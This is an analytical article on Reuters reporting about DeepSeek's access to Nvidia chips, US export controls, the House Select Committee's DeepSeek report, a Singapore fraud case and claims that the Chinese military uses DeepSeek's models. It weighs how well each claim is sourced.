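# Michael Martina's Reuters reporting on DeepSeek, Nvidia chips and the US Congress

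## Martina, DeepSeek and the chip rules

Michael Martina is a Reuters journalist who covers relations between the United States and China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that rivalled leading American ones. Over the following months Martina and several Reuters colleagues reported what US officials and members of Congress believed about the chips DeepSeek had used. The chips came from Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in AI processors. Since 2022 the US government has tried to keep Nvidia's best products out of China through export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced AI chips to China without a licence. R1's strength therefore raised questions about the controls as well as about DeepSeek.

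Martina has written about China since at least 2011. Early stories in the Mail & Guardian's *Michael Martina* archive cover Chinese diplomacy over Iran and the two Sudans. One from April 2012, written with Chris Buckley, reports that the activist Chen Guangcheng had escaped house arrest and was under US protection in Beijing. Martina's later work covers Washington more. The Japan Times' *Michael Martina*, an author page that goes back to April 2024, lists stories on arms sales to Taiwan, illicit chips passing through China to Russia, and American universities' research ties with Chinese ones. It also lists a story on a finding that China was subsidising the fentanyl trade, made by the House of Representatives' Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His reporting on DeepSeek combined two of these subjects, the diversion of chips and the committee's investigations.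 In June 2025 The Japan Times carried his report that a US official had accused the company of aiding China's military and evading export controls.

### DeepSeek's two models and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer Capital Management, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and founded DeepSeek in 2023. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen traces much of DeepSeek's skill to its parent. High-frequency traders win or lose by nanoseconds, so they build their own data centres and become very good at making hardware run fast. By Liang's account, High-Flyer had 100 AI chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019.

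In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. On January 20, 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users could read that working, which people on free AI services had not seen before, and Allen thinks this explains part of the excitement. DeepSeek had also reported that training V3 took 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). At $2 an hour that comes to about $5.6 million, though this covers only the final training run.

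By January 27 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US store. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17% to $118.58, cutting the company's value by roughly $600 billion. According to a Reuters story in The Standard of Hong Kong, investors feared that DeepSeek had matched rivals such as OpenAI with far fewer Nvidia chips than American firms used. DeepSeek put the number at about 2,000 H800s in one of its papers. If so few were enough, the thinking went, Nvidia's customers had been planning to buy too many chips.

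Nvidia answered the same day that serving DeepSeek's new users would require large numbers of its chips. CSIS cites a deeper argument from Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, that companies that learn to train models more cheaply tend to spend the savings on training better ones. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by March. Its statement also described DeepSeek's work as relying on computing power that was "fully export control compliant", a phrase that mattered more in Washington than on Wall Street. If Nvidia was right, DeepSeek had built R1 without breaking any rule, and Congress might reasonably ask what purpose the rules served.

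### What each chip lost, and when

The first controls restricted chips based on how much calculation they could do and how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Developers train a large model by splitting the work across many chips, which must keep passing results to one another, so a slow link leaves fast processors idle.

| Chip | What Nvidia reduced for China | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
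| A100 | Nothing | Free until August 26, 2022, then only under licence |
| H100 | Nothing | Only under licence from August 26, 2022, before Nvidia had begun to ship it |
| A800 (from the A100) | Speed of chip-to-chip links | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 (from the H100) | Speed of chip-to-chip links | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 (from the H100) | Amount of calculation | Free until April 9, 2025, then only under licence |

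The US government imposed the August 2022 restriction through a direct instruction to Nvidia. In a securities filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the company disclosed that it needed a licence for "any future export" to China of the A100 and the "forthcoming" H100. On October 7 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued a general rule. The rule covered only chips that crossed the thresholds on both measurements, so a chip that stayed under either threshold could still go to China.

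Officials knew about that opening but did not think it urgent. Government sources told CSIS that they had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, because designing a new product to fit the gap would normally take years. They had not realised that Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Each chip contains tiny electrical fuses that the company can blow to switch off a defective part. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links without reducing their processing power, and sold them as the A800. The links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Nvidia took the same approach with the H800, which also needed some minor redesign.

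Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration understood the problem by December 2022. It closed the gap ten months later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In the year between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, including some chips of little use for AI.

Nvidia made the opposite trade-off with its next chip for China, the H20. It has fewer processing cores than the H100, which makes it poor for training, but it keeps the fast memory that suits inference, or running a finished model to answer users. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, told Reuters in January 2025 that it was "probably the best chip in the world for inference" and wondered how long Washington would let Nvidia sell it to China. NVIDIA (2025) dates the new licence requirement to April 9, about ten weeks later. The company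 took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer had a use for. When the news became public on April 15, Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that the H20's high-speed connections had raised concerns about its use in supercomputers.

US policy has since loosened. In August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. By November 2026, a House committee had counted nearly 900,000 AI chips that Washington had approved for China in six months, according to CNA's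 *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These changes came too late to affect how DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, but they mean that any description of a chip as "barred" needs a date.

### Four ways to get the use of an Nvidia chip

A Chinese company that used Nvidia chips in early 2025 could have bought them before a ban, bought weaker chips that the rules still allowed, evaded the rules to get banned chips, or remotely used chips in another country.

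The licence requirement of August 2022 applied only to future exports, so buying chips before then was lawful. The Financial Times reported that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies, all big technology firms, had as many. Early buying cannot explain how a Chinese company got an H100, however, because Nvidia had not yet started shipping that chip when the restriction was introduced.

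The permitted weaker models were the A800 and H800, if bought before October 2023, and the H20, if bought between its launch after the 2023 rule and April 9, 2025. In DeepSeek's account, V3 used only chips bought this way. Buying them required no secrecy or middlemen, so there was little reason to try other routes while the sales were allowed. CSIS cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that large-scale smuggling had effectively no market as long as Chinese firms could buy A800s and H800s.

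Evasion means getting controlled chips in breach of the rules, for example by smuggling them or buying them through shell companies. Allen told a House subcommittee in later testimony, *DeepSeek*, that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described big H100 operations by early 2024. The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers sent servers to China and copied their serial numbers onto other machines, so that inspectors would find serial numbers that matched the paperwork. Allen also cited Wall Street Journal reporting that smugglers were trading Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100 family. In Martina's June 2025 story, which NDTV reprinted as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*,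 the US official described evasion through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

A purchase can evade the chip rules even if the chips never enter China. Since November 17, 2023, overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies have also needed a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In May 2025, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden-era scheme for licensing chips worldwide. This left some doubt about whether the 2023 requirement still applied, until guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that it did.

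Remote access means using, over a network, chips in a data centre outside China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau decided in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014. So in 2024 a DeepSeek subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence to buy an H100, but DeepSeek's engineers could have rented time on someone else's H100 in the same building without one. The AI Diffusion Rule would have narrowed this gap if it had been kept.

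The gap stayed open until November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the new rule requires a licence to supply chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12,000,000 units on the Bureau of Industry and Security's scale of processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the change as a way to stop circumvention of existing restrictions, although its own opinions had allowed remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable".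 Under the Bureau's published position at the time, a Chinese company that only rented foreign chips in 2024 or early 2025 broke no export control.

A disputed estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous industry sources, credited High-Flyer and DeepSeek together with at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. These chips could have come by different routes. High-Flyer could have bought the A100s before the ban, and either company could have bought the H800s and H20s while those models were permitted. Only the H100s, if they exist and are in China, suggest evasion of the export rules.

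### The question about the controls

Reuters' sources and members of Congress said at different times that a strong Chinese model shows that the chip controls failed, that they came too late, that DeepSeek evaded them, or that they were working. Some of these answers can be true together.

Many commentators in both countries took the first view, arguing that the rules had not held China back and that DeepSeek had shown huge stocks of advanced chips to be unnecessary. Allen finds some merit in the claim about the rules but none in the claim about chip stocks. He attributes DeepSeek's success mostly to timing. It trained on chips that a badly drafted rule had let through for a year, and the effects of the corrected rule had not yet appeared. On his account, R1 is evidence against the October 2022 controls but is little evidence either way about the October 2023 controls.

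The charge of evasion supports a different conclusion, that the rules may be sound but need more enforcement. The Select Committee took this approach in its April 2025 report on DeepSeek. The controls were also arguably having an effect already. Allen judged DeepSeek's January 2025 models to be about level with the best American ones of the previous summer, which put them slightly behind. Goodrich told Reuters that "God knows how capable they would be" with still more computing power.

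The implications for the chip controls depend largely on which chips DeepSeek had, when it got them and where they were. An H800 bought in the summer of 2023 would support the view that the controls came too late. An H100 in a Chinese data centre would suggest evasion, while one rented in Singapore would reveal a gap in the law. DeepSeek's own account cannot settle the question. As Allen told the subcommittee, a company that admitted to training on H100s in its own data centre would be confessing to illegal activity, so it would have good reason to name the H800 whether or not that was the whole truth. Better evidence had to come from Nvidia's sales records or from people willing to talk to reporters anonymously.

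## The House committee's report and the Nvidia records

Congress began debating R1 with little information beyond DeepSeek's own account. According to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked whether the model was as powerful as the company said. Senator John Cornyn repeated a suggestion that "China may be lying", but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have found a method that needed fewer chips. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blamed the Biden administration's AI policies for holding the United States back.

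On January 29, 2025, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Michael Waltz, President Trump's national security adviser. They asked him to consider restricting exports of Nvidia's H20 chip as part of the review of export controls that Trump had ordered on his first day in office. They wrote that DeepSeek's new model had made "extensive use" of the chip, citing a blog post by the researcher Lennart Heim.

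The two lawmakers said they "respectfully reject" the argument, already made by some commentators, that DeepSeek proved the controls did not work. They pointed out that DeepSeek's own founder had called the embargo on high-end chips a major obstacle, and that the company had relied heavily on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the rules. They concluded that Washington should update the rules more often. In January, the committee's leaders were arguing much as Allen later would, that the controls had come too late. They mentioned evasion only as a risk, when they asked for strict licensing of shipments through countries such as Singapore. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, although most of the goods went elsewhere.

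Alexandra Alper covered the letter for Reuters. Nvidia responded that its products "comply with all requirements set by the government". That did not really address the lawmakers' complaint that the government had set no requirement for the H20. Reuters had also reported that the administration was considering H20 curbs, which it imposed in April.

### Four findings and where they came from

On April 16, 2025, the day after the H20 restriction became public, the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The evidence for the report's four findings varies a good deal in quality.

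The committee's first finding was that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it keeps user data on servers in China. Researchers at the security firm Feroot Security found the links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's login page. The committee conceded in the body of the report that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed", but left that caution out of the executive summary.

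The committee's second finding is that DeepSeek manipulates its answers to suit the Chinese Communist Party, as Chinese law requires. The committee relied on Chinese regulations, an article in Wired and a test by Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for checking AI models. The committee wrote that the chatbot alters or suppresses 85% of its responses on topics the party considers sensitive. Promptfoo chose its questions because they were sensitive. Its post is titled *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, and if those questions are the 85%, it asked about 1,360 in all.

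The Republican majority dropped that condition in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), and claimed that "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses" are manipulated. A test made up of sensitive questions cannot support this claim, because it doesn't measure how often users ask such questions. The Democrats' version of the release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), omits the figure. It is also more careful about DeepSeek's training, describing the model as "likely trained" on unlawfully obtained material, where the Republicans wrote that it "was trained" on it.

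The committee's third finding was that DeepSeek "highly likely" used distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. American industry leaders told the committee they had "high confidence" that this had happened. OpenAI stated in a written submission that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data. It also said it saw similarities between R1's phrasing and that of its own models. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had worked under aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of international banking channels.

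Outsiders cannot inspect most of this evidence. Its main source, OpenAI, competes with DeepSeek but is also best placed to know, because it holds the records of who used its models. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also thought, in their SemiAnalysis report *DeepSeek Debates*, that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. The word "unlawful" in the committee's summary is harder to defend, because the only prohibition the committee quoted is in OpenAI's terms of use, and breaking a contract is not the same as breaking a statute. Distillation matters to the chip question because it would explain part of DeepSeek's low costs without hidden hardware.

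The report's fourth finding is that DeepSeek's model appears to run on Nvidia chips and "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands" that are restricted from export to China. The committee gathered original material on other subjects, including OpenAI's submission and Chinese corporate filings on DeepSeek's ownership, but on chips it relied on SemiAnalysis's estimate, Nvidia's financial filings and news stories. Two of those stories were Reuters reports about Singapore, neither of them by Martina.

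### What the committee wanted done

Most of the recommendations follow from the fourth finding. The committee wanted more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose budget had not kept up with its work. It also wanted controls on additional chips that perform well in training or inference, and gave as an example the H20, which had already needed a licence for a week. Finally, it called for controls on remote access, which the Bureau introduced in November 2026.

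Other proposals were meant to help detect violations. Whistleblowers who reported violations would get protection and a share of any penalty. Chipmakers might have to track the final users of their products and report them to the Bureau. Exporters would need to add location verification to chips before they could get a licence to ship them to countries with a high risk of diversion. This would make it harder to ship servers on to China and show inspectors false serial numbers. The committee also proposed a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models, which would limit DeepSeek's American market but not its access to chips.

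Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Nvidia on the same day. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) lists three requests: customer records, communications with DeepSeek, and any contracts with Chinese entities under US restrictions. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, the first request covered customers in 11 Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, with particular attention to Malaysia and Singapore. The lawmakers also wanted to know who ended up using the chips, and they gave Nvidia until April 30 to respond.

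Such records could help explain an oddity in Nvidia's accounts. The committee's chart put China's share of the company's revenue at 25% in January 2022 and Singapore's at under 5%, with the two positions reversing after the controls began. Yet chips physically shipped to Singapore brought in less than 2% of revenue. The committee asked whether Chinese customers were diverting chips sold through Singapore. Nvidia replied that it follows "the government's directions to the letter" and that the products in question go to places including the United States and Taiwan, "not to China". The revenue figures are consistent with either account because they are based on billing location, which doesn't establish who used the chips.

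### Counting the restricted chips

The committee's chip finding depends on what "currently restricted" means. The committee said DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, a figure it took from SemiAnalysis and divided among four chip models. All four models required an export licence when the committee published its report, but most of the chips probably did not when DeepSeek or High-Flyer bought them.

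| Chip | Estimated number | Licence needed on April 16, 2025 | Position when bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes | Free, if bought in 2021 as SemiAnalysis believes |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes | Free, if bought before October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, since April 9 | Free, because the estimate is from January 31, 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Yes | Barred from China throughout its time on sale |

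The H100s make up one sixth of the total and are the only chips on the list that were always barred. The description "tens of thousands" of restricted chips is therefore accurate for April 2025, but misleading as a measure of evasion.

The number of barred chips depends partly on when and where DeepSeek got them. If it bought all its H800s after October 2023, the number would double to 20,000, or a third of the total. The number could also fall to zero if DeepSeek rented its H100s in another country, which would have broken no rule at the time. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips and that they were to some extent spread across different locations, which is consistent with renting. But they also thought DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, which makes renting on that scale less likely. An invoice or a delivery address for the H100s would be more useful here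 than a better estimate of the total.

SemiAnalysis gave its estimate in round numbers and introduced it with "we believe". Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared around 50,000 chips of the H100 family, plus older A100s, and used them for trading, research and running models as well as training. In both parties' press releases, this became a claim that the model was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips". DeepSeek said it used about 2,000 chips to train V3. Both figures could be right, because SemiAnalysis counted all the chips the two companies had, while DeepSeek counted only those used in one training run.

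Patel and colleagues attributed DeepSeek's large stock of chips mainly to slow export controls rather than smuggling, writing, "The lag in export controls is the key". Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had drawn much the same conclusion in January, but the committee used the analysts' numbers to support a charge of evasion.

Later statements by the House Select Committee on China left out the report's qualifications. In *The Select* (2025), a newsletter dated April 25, the committee wrote that its report had revealed that chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other vendors. The report does not mention shell companies. In July, when Nvidia announced plans to resume H20 sales, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the April report had "detailed" how H20s "directly enabled" R1. The report only lists the H20 among DeepSeek's estimated holdings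 and recommends controlling it.

The claim about R1 may still be right. Developers train a reasoning model partly by having it produce very large numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. Producing answers is inference, which the H20 does well. Patel and colleagues noted that DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives no figure for computing power, and suspected that DeepSeek omitted it to avoid showing that it had more chips than people thought. These points make heavy use of H20s plausible, but they don't document it.

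### The Singapore fraud case

Apart from the estimated H100s, the committee's most concrete evidence of evasion by DeepSeek was a criminal case. The committee, citing a Reuters story of February 28, 2025, wrote that Singapore had charged three people "in connection with the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek", in violation of US export controls.

Kok's story, *Singapore charges three with fraud that media link to Nvidia chips*, is more cautious. Singapore had charged three men with fraud, and the domestic broadcaster Channel News Asia said it understood the cases to be linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges 3 with fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips* (2025), the charge sheets accused two of the men of conspiring to defraud a supplier of servers in 2024. The other Reuters story in the committee's footnotes,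 published three days later, has a headline reporting a minister's statement that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips". So when the committee wrote its report, it had not been publicly established whether the servers contained the chips.

Others then repeated the committee's version. FDD (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, cites Reuters as reporting that Singapore had arrested three people for violating US export controls after they allegedly sold chips to DeepSeek. A reader of the brief would think Reuters had established the claim itself, when it had only relayed it from a broadcaster.

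Prosecutors have since widened the case, charging a fourth person in April 2026 and four companies on July 1. Police allege that the accused lied about who would be the final user of servers bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus (*Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*, 2026). The four people accused at that point had not yet entered pleas. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported that the authorities had seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars and that preliminary investigations had traced servers from Singapore to Malaysia. Five days later prosecutors brought nine more charges against one of the accused, for a total of 11. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported an allegation that he had spent more than 38 million Singapore dollars of the proceeds on a house.

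CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reports that a fifth person appeared in court on November 13, 2026. The defendant, the director of a Singapore company, faces 41 charges, which concern 917 servers according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

If the prosecutors are right, people in Singapore deceived American manufacturers about where a large number of servers were going, as one would expect if buyers were evading export controls. That lends some support to the committee's general suspicion that Singapore is a transit point. It is much weaker evidence for the charge against DeepSeek, because the alleged offence under Singapore law is deceiving a supplier, and prosecutors can prove that without showing which company in China, if any, received the servers.

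### What Nvidia's records added

Nvidia handed over documents about its work in 2024, and Moolenaar described some of them in a letter to Lutnick on January 28, 2026. Nellis (2026) first reported the story for Reuters in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. According to the letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek make its training much more efficient through "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". In an internal report, Nvidia boasted that V3 had needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek's model to its business customers as a ready-made package.

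Moolenaar argued that this help let DeepSeek get nearly the best performance in the world out of deliberately weakened chips, and so defeated the purpose of the controls. The documents establish that the two companies worked together, which outsiders could only have guessed before, but they are weaker evidence of what the help accomplished. DeepSeek had already published the GPU-hour figure, and both quoted phrases appear in its December 2024 paper on V3. An Nvidia employee who copied them into a report was not necessarily vouching for them, and the figure and phrases do not separate Nvidia's contribution from DeepSeek's.

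The internal Nvidia records quoted in the letter, the first to become public, describe ordinary customer support for a lawful chip, the H800, which fits badly with the committee's earlier emphasis on evasion. The 2.788 million GPU-hours would take about 58 days on the roughly 2,000 H800s that DeepSeek reported using. Moolenaar described the H800s as "export-controlled", which was true by 2024, when Nvidia helped DeepSeek, but does not show that DeepSeek bought them after October 2023. The letter contains no Nvidia record of an H100 at DeepSeek, though this proves little because smuggled chips would be unlikely to appear in the manufacturer's own correspondence.

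Moolenaar did not accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping China's military. He acknowledged in the letter that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist at the time and that nothing in the public record identified it as a military contractor. Nvidia had treated it as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support". Evidence of military use came later. Moolenaar cited an October 2025 study by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, which drew on Chinese procurement records. He also cited reports that military hospitals and mobilisation planning offices had begun using DeepSeek's models.

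Moolenaar was arguing about a different chip, the H200, which is more powerful than the H800. Earlier that month the Trump administration had approved its sale to China on condition that buyers did not assist the military. Moolenaar reasoned that if Nvidia could not tell in 2024 what DeepSeek would become, exporters could not reliably make that promise about any Chinese customer. The argument has force, but it supports more than stricter paperwork. DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, so an army can use them without having the chips that trained them. A civilian laboratory could keep every H200 in its own building, comply with the condition and still supply the military with a model. Moolenaar seemed to accept this, writing that proper enforcement would be essential even if it stopped H200 exports to China entirely.

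In its reply to Reuters, Nvidia disputed that the Chinese military needs American products but did not address the technical help. "China has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications," the company said, adding that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. Even if China has enough chips, that does not answer Moolenaar's point about DeepSeek, because the military could run DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips after Nvidia had helped to train them.

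## What unnamed officials and sources told Reuters

While the House committee worked from company records, published estimates and news stories, Reuters reporters were interviewing people who would speak only anonymously. At the end of January 2025, Freifeld (2025) reported in *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips* that the Commerce Department was examining DeepSeek's hardware. The story relied on one person familiar with the matter, who also said that organised smugglers were sending AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

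Freifeld could not determine whether DeepSeek had used chips barred from China. Singapore's trade ministry cited Nvidia's comment that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore, so the ministry's statement was not independent evidence. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, thought some of DeepSeek's chips were still legal, some had shipped before a ban, and some seemed "very likely to have been smuggled".

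### The June 2025 interview

On June 23, 2025, Reuters published a much stronger story, headlined "DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says". The Bangkok Post's copy credits Michael Martina and Stephen Nellis, but a Hoover Institution reading list (2025) credits only Martina, and several newspapers reprinted the story without a byline. It is the only major Reuters story on DeepSeek's chips known to carry Martina's name.

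Most of the claims in *DeepSeek aids China’s military, evades export ban* (Martina and Nellis, 2025) came from one senior State Department official, who asked for anonymity to discuss government information. The official spoke as "we" and, when asked about sanctions, replied that the department had "nothing to announce at this time", which sounds more like an authorised briefing than a leak. If so, the story is good evidence of what the State Department believed, or wanted people to believe, but weaker evidence about DeepSeek. The Commerce Department, not the State Department, enforces export controls, and Martina and Nellis did not report what its inquiry had found.

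| Claim in the June story | Who made it | What Reuters could check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek willingly supports China's military and intelligence operations | The official | No check reported | China's defence ministry rejected it three days later |
| Procurement records of the PLA and China's defence industry mention DeepSeek more than 150 times | The official | Could not verify the records | None reported |
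| DeepSeek shares user data with China's surveillance apparatus | The official | No check reported | DeepSeek did not answer questions about privacy |
| DeepSeek has access to "large volumes" of H100s | The official | No check reported | Nvidia said DeepSeek used H800s |
| DeepSeek has H100s that it got after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000 | Three other sources | Could not verify the number | Nvidia said DeepSeek used H800s |
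| DeepSeek tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia | The official | The official gave no details | DeepSeek did not answer |
| DeepSeek is seeking remote access to chips in Southeast Asia | The official | No check reported | None reported |

In a brief reply, the Chinese ministry's spokesman Zhang Xiaogang objected to "any slander and smear against the Chinese side", according to *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*, a story in the state-run China Daily (Jiang, 2025).

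Reuters distributed at least two versions of the story. In the text that NDTV carried, the official's claims reflected "a growing skepticism in Washington" that DeepSeek's capabilities "may have been exaggerated and relied heavily on U.S. technology". The Japan Times (2025) and Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*, as reprinted by the Pakistani magazine Profit, have "a growing conviction" instead. Read literally, the first wording is backwards, since someone sceptical that DeepSeek's capabilities were exaggerated would be inclined to believe the company. The second wording fixes this but makes Washington sound surer. Neither version names anyone who held the view.

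The sentence also joins two ideas that don't fit together well. If DeepSeek secretly had many H100s, it understated the cost of building its models, but that doesn't mean it exaggerated what they could do, which anyone could test by downloading them.

### Military use and military support

The official said that DeepSeek's help for the military went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models, alleging that the company had chosen to help and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. This matters because a Chinese army unit could run DeepSeek's free models without the company's involvement, just as Amazon, Microsoft and Google were offering them to their own customers.

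The 150 mentions in procurement records cannot establish that by themselves. A record might mention DeepSeek because the army was hiring the company or wanted a contractor to build software on a free DeepSeek model.

Public evidence arrived in October 2025, and most of it was of the second kind. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* examined notices on a PLA procurement platform and found dozens from the previous six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted there each day, though the military may keep its more sensitive purchases off the platform. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware firm that is based in a coal-mining region and builds mainly on Huawei's chips.

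The same week, Baptista and Potkin (2025) published *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a Reuters review of hundreds of patents, research papers and procurement records. They saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that indicated use of Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Jamestown had given Reuters its findings early, and the two sets of tenders probably overlap, so they should not be counted as separate discoveries.

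The two studies strongly suggest that the Chinese military wants DeepSeek's models and has begun to use them. The defence company Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that claim or establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

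How much the military relies on DeepSeek is less clear, and Jamestown describes adoption as "nascent". Specialists at a PLA academy judged R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. They considered V3 more suitable but found that it sometimes gave unstable advice, including overly aggressive choices of target.

The State Department later took responsibility for the official's stronger claim, that DeepSeek itself was helping. A department spokesperson told Baptista and Potkin that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so, which was almost identical to the official's wording in June. This makes it more likely that the June interview reflected an official position. But the spokesperson's quoted answer gave no example of the help, and a repeated claim from the same department does not corroborate the first.

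The claim about user data has had even less support. The official said that DeepSeek was already passing user information and statistics to China's surveillance apparatus. Chinese law obliges companies to hand over data on request, and the House committee had pointed to DeepSeek's links with China Mobile. These facts make the claim plausible, but they don't show that DeepSeek gave data to the security services. US Commerce Department bureaus had already acted on the risk. In March 2025, *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (Freifeld, 2025) reported the bans, citing unnamed sources. The possibility of a transfer is enough reason for a department to restrict what its staff install.

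### Whether DeepSeek had H100s

The official said DeepSeek had "access to" "large volumes" of H100s, which could include chips rented in another country. The three other sources said that DeepSeek "has" H100s and that it procured them after the ban. They also said the number was "far smaller" than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company, identified by Tom's Hardware as Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, had given CNBC in January. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 H100s, out of about 50,000 chips of the wider H100 family, would be consistent with both descriptions.

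Nvidia disagreed with all of them. "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100," a spokesman told Martina and Nellis. The company did not explain what it had reviewed. The internal documents that Nellis later reported on fit Nvidia's account, but smugglers would have tried to stay out of the company's records. DeepSeek may also have trained its published models on H800s, as Nvidia said, and had some H100s for other work.

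According to the headline, a US official said that DeepSeek "evaded export controls", but the official did not go that far. In the text, the official said that DeepSeek "sought to use shell companies" to evade the controls and was employing "workarounds", but declined to say whether it had succeeded. "Sought to evade" would therefore have been accurate. The three sources, whom the headline does not mention, provide better support for "evaded".

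Even the three sources do not quite settle whether the purchase broke the rules. Until November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad could buy H100s for use outside China without a licence. Martina and Nellis gave no purchase date more exact than "after the ban", and no location for the chips. If the chips were in China, or a subsidiary bought them after that November, the purchase broke the rules unless it was licensed; otherwise it may not have.

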